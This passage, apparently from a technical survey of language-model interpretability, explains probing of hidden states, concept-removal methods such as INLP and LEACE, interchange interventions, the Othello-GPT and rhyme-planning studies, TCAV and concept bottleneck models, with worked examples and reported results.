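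Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models obscured a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions, so any information in Llama's hidden states about whether Llama will succeed would also predict Gemma's success most of the time. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not.

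On these questions, each model's own states gave better predictions for all three sets of factual questions. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The paper describes it as about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

For Gemma on the TriviaQA questions, the difference was 0.034 and the share 6.8%. Dividing the difference by the share gives a remaining distance of 0.5, so the probe on the other model had an AUROC of about 0.50 and the probe on Gemma's own states about 0.53. The same calculation for the other eight results puts the self-probes between about 0.50 and 0.57, which is higher than the probes they were compared with but barely better than guessing.

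These averages include early layers, where the advantage was small or absent. The advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from recalling facts. In a follow-up that compared the best layers, Ashuach and colleagues found differences of 0.030 to 0.081 for the same three models.

The restricted test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. The two models' results are opposite on every question in the test, so if that probe has picked up signs that the other model will succeed, those signs always point the wrong way. This may explain some of the gap. But the probe could be misled this way only if the other model's states contained information about that model's own success, so the result is still evidence of some private information about facts.

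For mathematics, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage at any depth, even on questions where the models disagreed. The other model's states were often better on one of the two sets, but each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 questions in that set. Success in mathematics may depend mainly on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent, while success on factual questions depends more on which facts a model happened to learn.

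These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, who gave their probes an answer as well as a question and claimed that a model contains more knowledge than it expresses. A fact can be hidden in one model even if another model also contains it.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

Researchers have also used probes to detect errors after a model has answered. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, improved on existing methods by probing the hidden states at the exact words of the answer. If a model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast", they would probe the state at "Sydney", since a probe on the final token might miss much of the information. But their detectors generalised only between tasks that needed similar skills, so they found no evidence of a single signal for truth across all tasks.

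In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) give a reason why even a well-trained detector might fail. They find that some errors draw on a model's real associations with the subject, as when it names Sydney as Australia's capital because it has learned many links between the two. Other errors have no such basis, as when it makes up a record label for a band it has no information about. The hidden states for errors without such associations formed distinct clusters that were easy to detect. The hidden states for errors based on associations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors failed on them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled something, not whether what it recalled is true.

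This could also explain why the probes in *Masked by Consensus* had an advantage for facts but not for mathematics, since a sign of successful recall would be specific to each model and of little use for a calculation. It fits the Volvo example less well, because the wrong answer "BMW" came from a real association with "B58" and the probe still ranked both correct answers first. Ranking answers to the same question may be easier than judging a single answer, because anything that depends only on the question affects all the candidates. One example cannot settle this, but sorting the questions in *Inside-Out* by type of error would show whether its probes also succeed on errors based on strong associations.

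## Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds

A probe may separate true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones, using information that never affects the model's output. One reason is that some changes in a network's activity have no effect on its later parts. In GPT-2 small, for example, the second matrix of an MLP block turns the activity of 3,072 neurons into a vector of 768 numbers. The neurons' activity can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the block's output. A probe trained on those neurons can still use these directions. A property may also be decodable only because it correlates with another property that the model does use.

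To test for use, researchers remove the information from the hidden states or replace it, and check whether the output changes as expected.

### Removing what a probe finds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts with a trained linear probe and subtracts from each hidden state the part that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

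$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Every state then has $w \cdot h' = 0$, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. If the property has several classes, the probe has a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the projection is $h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The result lies in the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero.

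In the earlier four-noun example, the mass-mean direction was (2,1). The plural noun at (3,2) has a score of 8, so the projection subtracts 8/5 of (2,1) and leaves (−0.2, 0.4), which has a score of 0. The other plural moves to (0,0), and the two singulars move to (−0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.4). All four nouns now lie on one line, with the plurals between the singulars. Logistic regression can do no better than a guess that ignores the state, but a nonlinear probe can still pick out the plurals by checking which nouns are in the middle.

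One projection was enough here because $w$ was the difference between the class averages. Other linear probes usually find a somewhat different direction, and removing it leaves some linear information behind. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected states, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove the difference between words associated with men and with women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

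Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed a property from BERT's final hidden states, passed the altered states to the part that predicts the word, and measured BERT's accuracy, which was about 94% before any removal. Removing many dimensions does damage regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

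| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
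| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with importance to the model (rank correlation 0.085). Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase results show that a model may not need a property at a layer where a probe can decode it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

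The evidence that BERT does use the other properties varies in strength. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. For grammatical links, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. BERT could also see the word it had to predict, which makes the task unusually easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57% to 4.67% whether they removed grammatical links or random directions. This version of the experiment therefore gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical links to predict words.

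### Removing correlated features by mistake

Even a large drop compared with random directions can be misleading. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. The proof applies to probes trained to make the gap between the classes as wide as possible, as logistic regression does if it trains for long enough on separable data. If a correlated feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, tilting the probe towards that feature widens the gap.

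Suppose the first number in a hidden state encodes whether a noun is plural (1) or singular (−1), and the second encodes whether it is the subject (1) or the object (−1). If all the plurals in the training data are subjects and all the singulars are objects, the states are (1,1) and (−1,−1). The direction (1,0) would separate them perfectly, but (1,1) leaves a wider gap. Projecting out (1,1) moves both kinds of noun to (0,0), which removes the information about whether they are subjects as well as whether they are plural. A singular subject at (−1,1) scores 0 along (1,1), so the projection leaves it unchanged and it can still be identified as singular.

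Kumar and colleagues also ran INLP on classifiers that did not use the property at all. Afterwards, the classifiers either used the property or were less accurate at their main task. A drop in accuracy after amnesic probing therefore does not prove that the model used the property.

### Removing a property with the smallest possible change

A later method, least-squares concept erasure, removes less from the hidden states. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers, as measured by the usual training losses, can do no better than ignoring the hidden state if and only if every class has the same average state. Making the averages equal is therefore enough. For a property with two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the method amounts to

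$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

It moves each state along $\delta$ by a distance set by the covariance matrix, which accounts for correlations between dimensions so that the average squared change is as small as possible. The guarantee does not cover every measure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an AUROC different from 0.5, because AUROC depends on how the examples rank, not their averages.

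The 2023 paper repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, intervening on one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and did the most damage at layer 6. The new method removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Linear probes for parts of speech work best in earlier layers, so a property may be easiest to decode at one layer while the model depends on it most at another.

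Because each removal is so small, researchers can apply the method at every layer without destroying the model's output. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The same pattern appeared in all seven LLaMA and Pythia models tested. An older removal method raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, so the apparent importance of a property depends heavily on how researchers remove it.

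These results are good evidence that the models use something closely tied to parts of speech. They don't rule out Kumar and colleagues' objection, because making the class averages equal also removes the part of any other feature that correlates linearly with the property. A newer method, SPLINCE, protects one such feature by preserving its covariance with the hidden states, but researchers must know which feature to protect and have labels for it.

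### Adding and exchanging information

Removal tests whether a model needs some information. Researchers can also test whether changing the information is enough to change the output. The simplest way is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction may be a probe's $w$ or the difference between two class averages. If adding the plural direction at "cat" makes "are" more probable as the next word, the direction influences the model's choice of verb. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may change several features at once, and that a direction found on one kind of text may not work on another. A large $\alpha$ can also produce hidden states unlike any the model produces on its own.

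An interchange intervention replaces the information with a value from another input. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows. For example, a model might choose between "is" and "are" by first working out whether the subject is plural and then picking the matching verb. The hypothesised variable is the subject's number. A researcher runs the model on "The cats near the tree" (input A) and "The cat near the trees" (input B), and then runs B again with its value along $v$ swapped for A's:

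$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1. This is activation patching restricted to one direction. If the hypothesis is right and $v$ carries the subject's number, the model should now prefer "are". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the model gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The researcher can take $v$ from a probe or use distributed alignment search, which trains $v$ directly to make the swaps succeed.

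### Othello-GPT

These tests are most convincing when researchers can work out exactly what the output should be after each change, as they can in a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was a list of the squares (such as "D3") played in each game, with no information about the rules or the board.

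On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20%.

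To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its hidden states until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different colour. They edited the hidden state at the latest move in successive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never encountered those positions, so it must have been computing legal moves from the edited board.

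Linear probes failed because Li and colleagues had chosen the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a probe can recover the colour only by combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

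Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by steering, adding a probe's direction to the hidden states at every layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. They had trained the probes only to predict the board, not to change the model's moves, so the successful edits are strong evidence that the model uses these directions.

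The model's representation of the board does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to combine the board with other methods.

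### Interventions that create the effect they are looking for

A successful swap does not always mean that the model normally uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that simply copies its input. For an input $x$, its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

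The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ does not involve the third neuron. Swapping the value along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the neurons from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears completely successful only because it moves the difference between the inputs from the first neuron into the second, which the network never normally uses.

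The same thing happened in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John handed the menu to", which should end with "Mary". The model chooses the name by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second, so swapping this information between sentences should make it choose "John". Distributed alignment search found a direction in the neurons of layer 8's MLP block, and swapping the activity along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. But swapping the activity of the whole block slightly increased that preference. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot by itself affect the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, reducing the preference by 141% before the removal and 128% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average preferred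 the wrong name.

The result could also mean that the block contains two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because similar directions probably exist in every MLP block between two parts of the model that exchange information.

The risk is greater if researchers can look for the variable along curved surfaces as well as straight directions. An alignment map is an invertible function that rearranges a hidden state so that each variable of the hypothesised algorithm has its own coordinates. The researcher swaps those coordinates and then reverses the map. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one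 of which is that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the hidden state and compute the variable itself, just as a large probe can learn a task that the model never learned.

This also happens in practice. On the task with Mary and John, flexible maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the map needed does provide information about the model. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but it requires assuming that the model represents the variable linearly.

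### Where a language model plans a rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can decode with what the model uses, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They gave each model the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the second line had to end in a rhyme, such as "night". A model might choose that rhyme at the line break, before writing any of the second line, or it might look back at "fright" when it reaches the rhyming word.

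In the largest model of each family, and in Gemma 3 models of every size, linear probes predicted the coming rhyme better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced hidden states with ones from a first line ending in a different word, such as "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The table gives the results of replacing the states at every layer.

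| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information at the line break. In that model, replacing the last word's state stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as replacing the line break's state began to change it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the best single layer.

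In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the last word's state in later layers still made the models rhyme with the new word, even though the line break could already have received the original rhyme by then. This suggests that the near-zero results at the line break were not due to redundancy, where a model has two usable copies of the rhyme and ignores a change to one. Steering gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family. The exact percentages are less certain, because the patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, and success at the best layer in Gemma 3 27B ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

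## Measuring the effect of concepts chosen by the researcher

Changing a disc on an Othello board or a rhyme in a couplet tests one piece of information in a carefully built input. A researcher may also want to measure how much a concept affects a model's output across many ordinary inputs, such as how much mentions of bad food affect a model's ratings of restaurant reviews. Most methods for this explain classifiers, which assign each input to a class. The best-known method was first used on images.

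### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The researcher defines a concept, such as "striped", by collecting examples of it, such as thirty photographs of striped objects, and also collects random photographs for comparison. The researcher then trains a linear probe on the hidden states at one layer to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

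The next step measures how the output would respond if the hidden state moved slightly along $v$. Let $F_k(h)$ be the logit that the later layers compute for class $k$ from the hidden state $h$. The directional derivative for input $x$ is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{F_k(h+\epsilon v) - F_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla F_k(h)\cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla F_k(h)$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each entry of $h$. If the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), then $S$ = 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. This is positive, so a small step along the concept vector raises the logit.

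The TCAV score is the share of inputs in class $k$ with a positive derivative:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

If 72 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative for "striped", the score is 0.72. This score means little by itself, because the normal of a classifier fitted to two sets of random photographs is a meaningless direction but can also score high. If the later layers were linear, for example, the gradient would be the same for every photograph, so almost any direction would score exactly 0 or 1.

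Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Other researchers compare the scores with those of random concepts. A score of 0.72 would be good evidence of an effect if random concepts usually scored between 0.45 and 0.55, but not if they often scored above 0.8.

### Sentiment in a toxicity classifier

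Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, applied TCAV to a RoBERTa model that detects toxic comments and several subtypes, such as insults and threats. They defined each of five sentiment levels by inserting 100 adjectives into "They are ...". They computed each concept vector by averaging the hidden states of 50 such sentences, without using a classifier, and calculated TCAV scores on 1,000 random tweets. As a check, they added the sentences to random tweets and measured how much the model's probabilities rose.

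| Concept | Score, toxicity | Score, insult | Rise in probability, toxicity | Rise in probability, insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Profanity | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Both measures indicate that negative sentiment makes the model more likely to detect toxicity and insults. A TCAV score of 0 means that no input had a positive derivative, so it can come from a concept that always lowers the output as well as from one that has no effect. Random tweets also scored 0, perhaps because an average hidden state includes whatever all tweets have in common. The zeros therefore show only that these concepts raised the output no more often than random text did.

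The measures gave different results for a concept made by mixing very negative and very positive sentences. Adding these sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average, almost as much as negative sentences did, but the TCAV score was only 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues consider this a strength of TCAV, since the mixture is not a coherent concept. But it means a low TCAV score does not rule out a large effect on the output.

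The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of social groups. Even very positive sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims had high scores for toxicity, while negative sentences about disabled people did not. The model's developers had already tried to reduce this kind of bias, so TCAV revealed bias that their measures had not fully removed.

### Unstable scores and mixed concepts

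Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, report that TCAV scores vary between runs because each run uses different random examples. A score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They tested images, tables and text, including film reviews processed by BERT and by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With $N$ random examples, the variance of the concept vector fell roughly as $1/N$, but in most settings the variance of the score stayed about the same. The score counts only whether each input's derivative is positive, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of a derivative that is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores.

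Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead change the score by replacing each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, the derivative of 0.08 above counts as 0.53 instead of 1, and a derivative of 3 counts as almost 1. Assuming the derivatives are normally distributed, they prove that a single concept vector fitted to all the examples, with a suitable $\alpha$, gives the same average as the multi-run method with no more variance. Splitting the examples is therefore advisable only with the original score.

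A stable score can still measure the wrong concept, because concept vectors, like other probes, can pick up correlated properties. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this problem in image models. In a skin cancer classifier, the concepts were so entangled that the scores could not be interpreted, and changing the negative examples substantially altered what a vector represented. They found that vectors for the same concept in different layers affect the network differently, so a score from one layer may not hold for the whole model. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether the vectors of related concepts resemble each other as expected.

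Even when a vector represents only the intended concept, the derivative of the logit along it describes just the effect of small changes. Suppose the logit changed by $s - s^2$ when the hidden state moved a distance $s$ along the concept vector. The derivative at $s = 0$ is 1, so TCAV would count the effect as positive, but moving a distance of 2 would lower the logit by 2. Adding a sentence to a text can move the hidden state a long way, and in directions other than $v$ as well.

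### Comparing texts that differ in one concept

A more direct approach is to change the concept in the text and see how the output changes. If $x$ is a review that criticises the food and $x'$ is the same review with praise for the food, the individual causal concept effect on a model $f$ is

$$f(x') - f(x)$$

Averaging over many pairs gives the causal concept effect, a global measure. Such pairs are hard to find, so Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid people to write them for *CEBaB*. The writers started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and edited the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise in each, leaving the rest alone. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The finished collection has 15,089 texts, each with star ratings from five people.

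The pairs show how much each aspect affects both people's ratings and a model's. The table gives the average rise in stars when an aspect changes from negative to positive, for the human raters and for a BERT model that Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned to predict ratings.

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

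BERT ranked the aspects in the same order as people did, but gave more weight to service and ambiance.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. Their baseline looked for a different real review with the desired combination of aspects, such as bad food, good decor and bad service. It then subtracted the model's output on the original review from its output on the matching one. Separate classifiers identified which aspects each review praised or criticised. For BERT, this simple baseline was the best overall at predicting both the direction and the size of the effects. INLP, the removal method from the previous section, tied with it on direction alone, and TCAV did worse.

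The comparison put TCAV at a disadvantage, because TCAV was not designed to predict the effect of a particular edit. For a review that does not mention the food, the version tested gives the same result whether the edit adds praise or criticism. The baseline was given the edit to predict and also had classifiers trained on labelled aspects. Still, the same limitation affects anyone who uses a TCAV score to predict what would happen if the food were better.

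CEBaB covers only short reviews and four concepts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark of synthetic job applications, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. They specified which concepts influence which others, sampled a value for each and had GPT-4o write the texts. To change a concept, they updated every concept that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same random factors, template and invented author. For instance, changing a job applicant's gender could also change their education and work experience.

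Matching again performed best. The best version used the hidden states of a model fine-tuned on the same task to find the most similar text with the desired concept. In 74% of comparisons between two changes to a text, it correctly predicted which would affect the output more, compared with about 50% for guessing. Least-squares concept erasure scored 46%, though Toker and colleagues ran it only on the symptom descriptions. Methods that rank concepts across a whole data set, including one that builds on TCAV, also did worse than matching. The best matching method identified all three of the most important concepts in one example and two of the three in two others.

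Rewriting the text with a language model scored only 49%, although an earlier study had found that this method outperformed matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits in CEBaB, whereas in LIBERTy they must predict how a change affects other concepts. Matching uses texts from the same generator, which already reflect those relationships. Matching might do less well with texts from another source.

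The benchmark also measures how strongly models respond to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they did not fine-tune, responded less to demographic concepts, perhaps because of safety training. This held for the job applications, but in the interviews about workplace violence, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses concept effects to evaluate the explanations that language models write for their own answers. It counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions concepts in line with how much they affected the answer.

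### Searching for concepts that change the output

Concept methods can also build causal effects into the search for concepts. HI-Concept, which Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, discovers its own concepts instead of starting from the researcher's. It trains a small network to describe each hidden state by how strongly a few concept vectors, usually ten, are present, and then to rebuild the state from that description. The rebuilt state should lead to the same prediction as the original. A further term in the training loss, the causality loss, rewards concepts whose removal changes the prediction:

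$$L_{\text{causality}} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{i} \left| F(g(p)) - F(g(p_{-i})) \right|$$

Here $p$ is the list of concept strengths for input $x$, $p_{-i}$ is the same list with concept $i$ set to zero, $g$ is the network that rebuilds the hidden state, and $F$ is the rest of the classifier.

When BERT classified news articles, removing a concept changed the predicted probabilities by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.025 for concepts from ConceptSHAP, an earlier method. The rebuilt states still gave the original prediction 99.9% of the time. Without the causality loss, the average change fell to 0.029.

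This result is weaker than it looks, because HI-Concept's training maximises almost the same quantity that the test measures. The effect of removing a concept also passes through the rebuilding network, which can learn to make each concept matter even if the original classifier combines information differently. In a separate test, four people marked the words in 100 articles that they thought had caused the prediction, and HI-Concept gave these words about twice as much weight as ConceptSHAP did. This suggests that the concepts make sense to people, but people may be wrong about which words BERT used.

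### Language models with a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions through named concepts, so researchers do not have to find them afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) converts existing language models into this form. For classification, the model computes a layer of neurons, one for each concept, and a linear layer then predicts the class from those neurons alone. Each concept's contribution is its neuron's activity multiplied by a weight. A user can therefore see exactly how much the "overpriced" neuron counted against a restaurant, but not whether that neuron measures only overpricing.

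ChatGPT supplied between 208 and 476 concepts for each data set, listed separately for each class. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into comparable vectors, then scored how well each concept matched each training text. Sun and colleagues also tried a correction that sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT had listed it for a class other than the text's. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting models with that of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

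| Data set | Bottleneck, no correction | Bottleneck, with correction | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Without the correction, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by about 1 to 5 percentage points. The correction recovers most or all of that loss, but it uses the right answer to set the concept scores. Suppose a negative review praises the food's amazing flavours but complains about the price. If ChatGPT listed "amazing flavours" as a concept for positive reviews, the correction sets that concept's score to zero for this review. The concept's neuron therefore learns partly to detect whether the whole review is positive. This is a form of leakage, in which a concept neuron carries information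 about the answer that its name does not describe.

Human raters gave the neurons an average score of 4.12 out of 5 for how well their names matched the texts that activated them most, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. Those texts are unlikely to reveal this kind of leakage, because a review that activates "amazing flavours" most strongly is probably positive in every respect. Mixed reviews would be a better test. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the model's classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about high prices, so the neuron mostly matched its name but may also have responded to other complaints.

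Leakage is harder to prevent when a model writes text, because a short list of concepts cannot contain everything needed to predict the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added unlabelled neurons alongside the concept neurons in a version of Llama 3 8B. The model could then ignore the concept neurons and get the same information from the unlabelled ones. To discourage this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled neurons, while training those neurons to make the classifier fail.

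They tested the result by steering. They set one concept neuron to a high value and checked whether the model wrote about that concept. On the encyclopedia topics, this worked 76% of the time with the extra training and 21% without it. On Yelp, the figures were 95% and 69%. The concept neurons evidently had much less influence when the model could bypass them.

The extra control sometimes worsened the perplexity of the generated text, which Sun and colleagues measured with an ordinary Llama 3 8B. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text. On Yelp, it was 13.0 for the bottleneck model and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, though the bottleneck model did slightly better on the encyclopedia topics. The concepts were also very broad, with only two to fourteen per data set, such as "sport" and "business". The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) still described research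 on concept bottlenecks in large language models as limited to a few promising studies. Leakage may also remain in the text-writing model, because training hides the concepts only from a linear classifier. A nonlinear network might still recover them, as with the word vectors after INLP.

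## Discovering concepts in neurons and activations

TCAV and concept bottlenecks can measure only concepts listed in advance, but a model may represent others. To find these, researchers start from the model's neurons or hidden states, look for patterns in the text that activates them, and name the concepts afterwards.

### Ranking and describing single neurons

The smallest unit to examine is a single neuron, a term that in this research often includes each of the $d$ numbers in a hidden state. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranks neurons in two ways. If researchers have labels for a property, they can train a linear probe to predict it and rank neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Without labels, they can train several networks separately and rank neurons by how strongly their activity correlates across the networks. According to the survey *Neuron-level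 Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), networks depended more on the top neurons in a ranking made without labels than on neurons tied to linguistic concepts. Those top neurons mostly tracked punctuation, conjunctions and a word's position in the sentence.

Researchers usually test a ranking of neurons by training a probe on only the top neurons and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, show that this partly measures the quality of the probe. They studied multilingual BERT on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of them, one type of probe was more accurate with a random or reversed ranking than another type was with its own best ranking. They also changed the top neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Ranking neurons by the difference in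 their average activity between labels best identified the ones the model used, although it did not give the most accurate probes.

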